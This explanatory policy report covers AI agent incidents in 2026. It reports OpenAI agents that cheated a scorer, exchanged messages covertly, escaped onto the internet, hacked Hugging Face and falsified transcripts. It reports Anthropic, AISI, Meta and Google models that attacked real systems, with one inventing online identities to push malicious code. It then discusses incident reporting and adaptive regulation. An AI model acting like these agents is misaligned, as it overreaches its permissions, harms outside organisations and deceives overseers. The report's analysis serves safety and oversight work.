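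According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks kept trying. They found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service, and then a way to reach the internet.

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research study what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into marking impossible tasks as passed.

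The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. They had already worked out the correct answers by cheating, and although they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, OpenAI's version did not.

Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent with no authority to give permission posted it anyway, along with a six-minute deadline.

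OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, as its blog post and technical report show.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents | None |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet | An internal team sees some of this, but the leaders who handle the July response do not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
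| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashes the shared service | OpenAI closes the routes it knows about and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back online | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an attack and discloses it on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI links them to Hugging Face on 20 July and says so publicly on 21 July |

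OpenAI noticed the break-in eight days after it began, and almost eight weeks after agents first reached the internet. Hugging Face noticed it sooner but could not say in its first statement which AI model was behind the attack, as Willison notes on his blog.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

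### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI blamed both the models and its own precautions. Its agents cheated to earn rewards, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded cheating, which became more common during the run.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for.

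In their outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly the week of 7–13 July. They did not examine the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although the investigators reported no undisclosed redactions that mattered to their conclusions. They relied on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

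Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they acknowledge that some of their drafting and editing decisions were influenced by concern that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, praised the outside report but complained that OpenAI's own account contained little about its decisions and safety culture.

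That complaint is fair. The reports explain in detail why the agents misbehaved, but to avoid the same mistake, a developer also needs to know why staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs.

### Anthropic finds four incidents and changes its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it reported three incidents on 30 July. The review had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

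In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the tests, and a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It then used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
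- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts, but stopped when it realized they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original incident and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might cause real harm but continued, and stopped only when the signs were unmistakable.

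Investigators also showed individual pieces of the evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It did not find a single cause in the model's training.

Anthropic published the first explanation quickly to avoid delaying the disclosure, but that explanation was wrong in a way that favoured the company. Incident reports should therefore give the basic facts within days and the causes only after someone has tested them.

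In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks better training explains some of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models are better trained or simply notice they are being tested. If they are noticing the test, the improvement might disappear in real use.

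### AISI, Meta and Google

AISI's incident differed from the others because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in total against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several online identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project, but the volunteer refused.

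Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unauthorized actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates come from one exercise, and AISI had set up some of the tasks wrongly, which made them appear impossible to complete within the rules. But some agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed.

Much less is known about the other two cases. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May during a test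 that Irregular ran. Gemini reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the intrusions only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

Some analysts suspected a publicity stunt. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes one who joked that Anthropic was boasting of more victims than OpenAI. Analysts there also objected that the models would not have hacked anyone unprompted. That objection is partly right, since the developers had told the models to hack something and removed their safeguards. But AISI has no product to advertise, and Google probably would not have waited four months to publicize a stunt.

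### What changed afterwards

The table separates what each organization said in August it had done from what it had not finished. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

| Organization | Reported as done | Promised or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its newest models; locked away the model behind most of the attack; made monitoring of reasoning compulsory in more training and tests | Fully automatic shutdown in severe cases; a review of how it handled early warnings |
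| Anthropic | Paused hacking tests and risky training; installed a system that blocks attempts to escape a test; set rules for outside testers | Manual review of some training tasks that were still on hold |
| AISI | Stopped the tests and isolated the machines involved | Live monitoring; finer control of internet access; a review by METR |
| Meta | Confirmed the incident | A full retrospective, which it promised to Fortune (2026) |

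Two of the changes address mistakes made in the incidents. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under new rules in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable and to write instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, which may be false.

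Outsiders cannot easily check most of these changes. But they can see that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, because the company had told the public about the hold and would have to explain reversing it. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others can test its analysis.

The clearest improvement is in outside access. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, they had to work from the company's own document. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but did not do so. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level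 System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would get the employee-level access that Anthropic had promised in September. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's four incidents over at least eight weeks.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation needs the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behavior. Even with better investigations, developers may not be able to contain their agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think tighter security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

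The incidents also drew attention in Congress. In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter about the Meta incident that called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. The letter is not binding, and the bill would bind companies only if enacted.

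The bill names the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but would not have required OpenAI to report it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that the bill's reporting duty excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind. If Congress takes up the bill, it should remove the exemption for tests that affect outsiders.

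### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

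The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a programme for reporting such mistakes in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation describes an unsafe event, even if nothing went wrong in the end.
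2. NASA's analysts read the report. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
3. NASA removes the details that would identify the person and returns the part of the form with their name, which serves as proof of filing.
4. NASA adds reports to a public database and describes common hazards in safety bulletins.

People who report get limited immunity. The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents do not qualify. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, investigates accidents.

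The system has received more than two million reports. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the reports.

AI has no system like this. If Google or Irregular knew in May that Irregular's test was connected to the internet, a confidential warning could have led all of Irregular's other customers to check for the same error. Anthropic had such an incident in January but did not find it until August. The July reports spread lessons quickly, but only after OpenAI's agents had attacked a company and the company noticed.

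METR comes closest to NASA's role because it is independent and cannot punish anyone. It has also published its own near misses. In August, it reported that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models and later probed its systems, without reaching sensitive data. But METR investigates developers only when they invite it, and it cannot offer them immunity.

Aviation's reporting system would need changes to work for AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so NASA can describe a mistake without revealing who made it. Only a few companies could have run a test with 1,200 agents, so a description of the attack would identify OpenAI. A reporting system for AI incidents could protect the engineer who reports a problem more easily than it could hide the company's identity. Immunity should also be limited to innocent mistakes, which would exclude a developer that skips monitoring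 to save money.

### Who must report to governments

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act.

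| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large frontier developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Similar to California | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or rights, disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
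| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 | Yearly reports from the new office | No general right to see the reports |

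The Hugging Face attack fits these definitions badly. It caused no deaths or injuries, so in California it could qualify only as deception. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. A regulator could argue that the attack qualified because the agents falsified records and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the falsified passages were small and did not increase the risk of catastrophe.

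The European code comes closer, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and an unreleased research model drove most of the attack. That is a serious gap if the most dangerous systems stay inside companies for months.

A reporting deadline also starts only once a developer knows about an incident. OpenAI told the public two days after the alert that exposed the agents, which would have met even New York's limit. Its failure was not noticing the agents sooner, which a reporting deadline cannot fix. Deadlines would help more in a case like Google's, where the company kept quiet for months, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*.

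Nobody outside government can yet tell how many reports developers have filed under these laws. California exempts the reports from its public records law and does not have to publish its first summary until 2027. New York's reporting requirement has not taken effect, and the EU has no public register of such reports. Summaries could at least include the number of reports that described near misses and how long each developer took to notice the problem, neither of which would reveal trade secrets.

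### What public databases count

Until governments publish such figures, researchers depend on databases of public reports. The AI Incident Database, which dates from 2020, collects reports from the press and the public about harm or near harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically picks out incidents from news articles. Both cover everything from fake videos to car crashes, so their totals are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe.

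The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for the Meta incident, so adding up entries would count it more than once. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred, but OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the same event as harm to property because the model altered another company's systems.

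Incident totals also depend on attention, because databases count only the incidents that someone notices and publishes. If 100 incidents happen every year and the share published rises from 10% to 30%, the number recorded rises from 10 to 30 a year, although AI is no more dangerous. Attention had this effect in 2026, when Anthropic's January incident and Google's May incidents both became public in September, after OpenAI's disclosure had led companies and journalists to look for more. A graph of attacks by disclosure date would show a sudden wave in late summer, though some of the attacks were months old.

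NASA has the same problem with voluntary reports and warns against using them to estimate how common a hazard is. Better estimates need a denominator, so AISI's figure of nine runs out of 43 is more informative than its count of 19 actions. Another laboratory could repeat the exercise and compare rates. Databases are still useful for finding kinds of failure nobody had thought to test for.

### Whether minor incidents teach or reassure

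After a minor incident, an organization may learn that its defences have a hole, or it may conclude that they work because nothing terrible happened. OpenAI's response in early July shows how easy it is to draw the second conclusion. Its security team found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The team closed the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests two days later. It had fixed the software flaws but not the agents' tendency to look for new ones, and within a day they had found another way out.

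Incidents can also end well by luck. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. But when researchers restarted the model from points within the same incident, it usually continued attacking, so the good outcome doesn't show that its training worked. In AISI's worst case, only one careful volunteer kept the agent from reaching its goal.

Unlike aviation investigators, people investigating an AI incident can run the same model through the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail and see how often the result differs. They should do this for every serious near miss, so that the developer learns how likely disaster was and does not judge only by the one outcome that occurred.

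Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation, wrote in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Agents in that attack were already trying to falsify their records. If future agents get better at this, investigators will see fewer incidents even if the danger grows, so a drop in incidents could be a bad sign.

The time between the first alert and a lasting stop is a better measure of learning than the number of incidents. AISI shut down all its runs within an hour of its first alert. OpenAI's first security alert came on 27 June, and it began permanently shutting down the tests 22 days later.

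## Rules designed to be revised and how they have performed

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change its course easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was leaded petrol, which carmakers had already designed engines around when officials began to take the danger seriously.

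Writers on AI policy call a closely related problem the evidence dilemma. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, warns that acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. Acting early is less risky if officials can easily change the rule later.

### The parts of an adaptive rule

The standard answer is adaptive regulation, which means rules written with built-in monitoring, review dates and procedures for revision. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the report of a conference on the subject, considers it for fields as different as self-driving cars and synthetic biology. A complete adaptive rule has four parts:

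1. an indicator that somebody monitors
2. a review date, or a trigger that starts a review
3. a person or body with the power to change the rule
4. a default that applies if nobody acts

It is easy to overlook what a testing rule allows when the evaluator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a policy blueprint that would let a developer release its model if the government's evaluator was late. A testing requirement with this default restrains developers only as far as the evaluator's staff can keep up. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and the evaluator can test 20. Ten models would reach the public untested, although nobody had decided that they should. If models had to wait for approval instead, those ten would be delayed, and their developers would press for a larger evaluator or quicker approvals.

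Rules can also include triggers that change them without a meeting. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that stricter access controls, independent review or suspension start automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear. Officials would also review the whole arrangement every three or six months. Xavier based this framework on other people's reports and has not tested it.

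### Five programmes out of 32

American presidents from Carter to Clinton told agencies to re-examine their old rules, with little visible result. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that had done better, mostly in health, safety and the environment. Of 32 candidates, five met both of their criteria, which were committing in advance to reconsider a rule and gathering new evidence for that purpose.

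The researchers ruled out over half of the candidates at the first step because they could not confirm that the agency had carried out the plan or that it involved substantive changes. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other agencies changed rules without collecting new evidence. The highway safety agency published studies of how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a change.

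The most complete programme covers air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. The agency repeatedly missed this deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. Still, the reviews changed the government's understanding of soot. Regulators first measured all airborne particles, but studies linked the harm most strongly to small ones, so the EPA moved its standard to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particles accounts for about two thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation.

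Aviation revises its safety rules in response to crashes rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate each crash, but it has no power to change the rules. By the time of the survey, it had issued more than 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities had implemented over 80% of them. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice.

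All five programmes keep the people who assess the evidence apart from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that no agency had enthusiastically promoted such a system for its own rules, and that Congress had imposed the best-known ones. Officials gave understandable reasons for their reluctance, namely that companies may not comply with a rule that might soon soften, that a reversal looks weak, and that re-examining old rules uses money an agency needs for new ones. Reviews also depend on continued funding. Scientists updated American nutrition standards about every five years until their core funding ended in 1995, and after that only when they could find sponsors.

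This exploratory survey covered one country and did not test whether adaptive programmes produce better results than fixed rules. It does show that a promised review date has little effect on its own. The EPA's reviews continued because Congress had written the deadline into the statute, so outsiders could enforce it in court.

### A three-year review against a fast capability

A review every three years would be quick by these standards. For AI it could be very slow. If a capability doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of

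*G* = 2^(*T*/*d*)

The table uses doubling times of seven and four months, based on METR's older and newer figures for the length of software tasks that agents can complete.

| Time between reviews | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
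| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |

If a regulator writes a rule for agents that can complete eight hours of skilled work, then by the first review agents could complete seven weeks of work at the slower growth rate, or about two years of it at the faster one. If each review also takes a year to turn evidence into a new rule, the rule in force can rest on evidence that is four years old, and capability will have grown 116-fold or 4,096-fold in that time.

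A trigger avoids part of this problem. A rule that required a review whenever the measured capability doubled would produce five reviews in three years at the slower rate and nine at the faster rate. The regulator would need enough staff for nine, and the measurement would have to keep working as models improved.

A duty to report serious incidents makes sense whatever models can do, but a numerical threshold can become outdated as they improve. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a developer could match a model at that threshold three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the European Union's lower threshold of 10²⁵. Xavier adds that developers now get much of their improvement after the initial training, or by letting models compute for longer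 when they answer, so a rule based only on training scale will miss some capable systems.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, its first, sorted AI by its uses and barely addressed general-purpose models. Lawmakers then had to rework it for generative AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. They also gave the Commission power to update parts of the law without a new act of Parliament.

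The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list or remove them. It can change the computing threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and it can designate individual models below that threshold. Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a change in the list or the threshold, and can extend that by another three. The Commission must also consider each year whether the high-risk list and the list of banned practices need changing, but neither list changes unless it acts, and altering the bans requires full legislation.

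So far the most important revision has been a postponement, made through ordinary legislation. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and many countries had not set up their enforcement bodies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than set final dates. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed start dates instead.

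| Duties | Original start | Start under the May 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The original law had a strong default, since the high-risk duties would have started in August 2026 unless lawmakers acted. But lawmakers went from a proposal to a deal delaying those duties in only about six months. The same deal added a ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, so the process can also tighten the law quickly when the public is angry enough. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for a gradual takeoff, kept their dates.

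### Review clauses in state laws

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework but does not prescribe the standards in it. Singer and colleagues see the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules. In *Regulating the Frontier*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) similarly considers mandatory transparency the right start for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

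The law has fewer provisions for acting on that evidence. According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the state's Department of Technology may advise the Legislature on redefining which developers the law covers, but legislators would still have to pass an amendment. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois come up for evaluation every year. Only a few companies meet them now, but the number could grow rapidly by 2030.

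Illinois assigns the duty of review to developers, who must re-examine their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, as the law firm Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must do so publicly and give a reason. Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits.

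New York and Illinois both built on California's law, and Illinois added audits while that law was still in its first year in force. None of the review clauses provides for this kind of adaptation. States that copy and improve one another's laws can move faster than one state amending its own, as long as Congress leaves them free to do so.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

A company can revise its own safety framework faster than any legislature can revise a law, because it needs nobody else's consent. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a useful example for judging what that speed achieves.

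By 2025 the policy defined dramatic acceleration as two years of ordinary progress in one, measured in effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the definition implies growth of 35², or roughly 1,200-fold, in a single year.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, and began publishing regular risk reports. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the first report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research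 before it could do all of it.

In its August report, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The report also defined the thresholds in more detail, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's best task-based tests could no longer show further improvement because models scored too close to the maximum. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

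METR later thought that Anthropic might already have crossed an early-warning threshold by July, before it published that report. This is hard to settle, partly because "twice as fast" can refer to several baselines. The 2025 policy used the average pace from 2018 to 2024, the August statement used the pace Anthropic would have had without AI, and METR's main public estimate used the pace before October 2025. If the pace of progress doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it only 1.8-fold, so a company could truthfully report either that it had reached a doubling or that it had not.

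No automatic slowdown followed. Anthropic's later steps, such as the delayed training run and the 14-day wait, went further than most rivals', but they were voluntary and the company can end them. Anthropic also took the measurements, wrote the definition and judged whether the threshold had been crossed.

Other companies have kept similar freedom. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached". FutureSearch puts the chance that Google reports crossing either threshold by late 2027 at about 30%. Each company defines its own thresholds, so a regulator would need a common definition to compare their assessments.

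### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ in what the regulator could change without going back to Congress.

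| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
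| What officials could adjust | Which dangerous models to block | Which models to approve | The standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and the required level of human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act would give the widest power to adjust to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI could require a developer to set and stay within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources that go into them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It could also loosen the limits later if the danger proved smaller. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

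Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would rule on each model separately, so it could respond to new dangers with each application. But approval comes before release, and much of the risk in a takeoff driven by AI research arises while a model is still inside the company. The FRONTIER Act depends most on its verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation praised the July version, which let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model in an emergency.

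The SAFE AI Act's weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. At the rate METR has measured since 2024, the length of software tasks that agents can complete would grow 23- to 64-fold in those 18 months. Several forecasters expect AI to replace human AI researchers before a law passed in early 2027 would be fully in force. Congress could shorten the wait by having CAISI start with temporary standards and replace them later, which suits an adaptive law better than a long search for the right first version.

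The executive branch can move faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A later administration could drop such a demand just as quickly.

### Keeping flexible rules from getting weaker

If officials can tighten a rule, their successors can also loosen it. The EPA's reviews have both tightened and loosened air standards. Loosening a rule is reasonable when new evidence shows that it is stricter than necessary, but dangerous when lobbying or competition drives the change without new evidence. OpenAI's clause about rivals allows the second kind of change, since a competitor's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own models safer.

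One remedy is to take the decision away from the companies. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for binding government safety standards with mandatory independent audits. They also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. If federal officials weaken their standards, this limits the damage only in states that have passed stricter ones.

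Some supporters of the original FRONTIER Act preferred to rely on competition. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, argued that freezing perfect rules in place would fail and that a market of independent verifiers would work better, as quoted by Capitol Releases. Verifiers could update their tests within weeks, but if developers choose and pay them, the most lenient verifier may win the most business. The government could prevent this by assigning verifiers to developers and revoking the licence of any verifier that missed dangers it should have found.

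The survey of American programmes suggests separating fact-finding from rule-making. A body like the air-crash investigators could measure AI capabilities and publish its findings, and another agency could set the limits. Officials could still ignore the findings, but the public would be able to see that they had done so.

Lawmakers could also make loosening harder than tightening. An agency might be allowed to lower a capability limit as soon as a trigger fired, but have to publish new evidence and wait 90 days before raising it. The drawback is that a mistaken limit would hold back useful models for at least three months. That delay is acceptable for most products, and an exception could cover urgent uses such as repairing software that attackers are already exploiting.

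## The growing economic and political weight of AI firms

Rules that officials can revise are useful only while a government can still impose them. In a long takeoff, a government's practical ability to impose and enforce costly rules on AI firms (its regulatory leverage) could shrink every year. As the firms grow, more investors, workers and public services depend on them, so the same rule hurts more people.

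Suppose AI makes up 1% of a country's economy and doubles its share every year, and a safety rule would cut the sector's output by a tenth. In the first year the rule costs 0.1% of national income, which few people outside the industry would notice. Three years later it costs 0.8%, and after five years 3.2%, about as much as a serious recession. The danger may have grown even faster, but voters would feel the cost at once and might never see the disaster the rule prevented. If the government had introduced the rule in the first year, the industry would have adapted to it while growing.

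A long takeoff also gives the public time to turn against the industry, as many American voters did in 2026.

### Two kinds of business power

Instrumental power is the influence companies gain by acting in politics, for example by lobbying, funding campaigns or hiring former officials. Structural power comes from companies' place in the economy. Officials may drop a rule without being lobbied if they fear it would reduce growth, investment, tax revenue or military advantage.

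The political scientist Charles Lindblom set out the structural argument in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*. Governments in market economies leave most decisions about investment and jobs to private companies, but voters blame the government when the economy does badly. Officials can forbid a company to pollute but can't order it to invest, so they have to give it reasons to. In a 1982 essay Lindblom compared the market to a prison, because many reforms lead to unemployment, which acts as a punishment even if nobody intends it.

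This argument alone doesn't explain why companies sometimes lose. In the 1970s Congress passed major laws on clean air, workplace safety and consumer products, often against strong business opposition. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that companies have an advantage on issues that voters ignore, because lawmakers rely on business for expertise and face no political consequences for following its advice. Companies lose much of that advantage once an issue becomes prominent.

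Structural power also depends on whether a company can leave. In a 2014 article, Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the British and American bank rescues of 2008. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain, so it could refuse the British government's capital. Healthy American banks depended on the American market, so their regulators could push them into a scheme that turned out better for taxpayers than Britain's. The same reasoning suggests that the United States has more leverage over the leading AI developers than a small country does, because their investors and many of their customers are in the United States, while they could stop serving a small country.

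### What depends on AI companies in 2026

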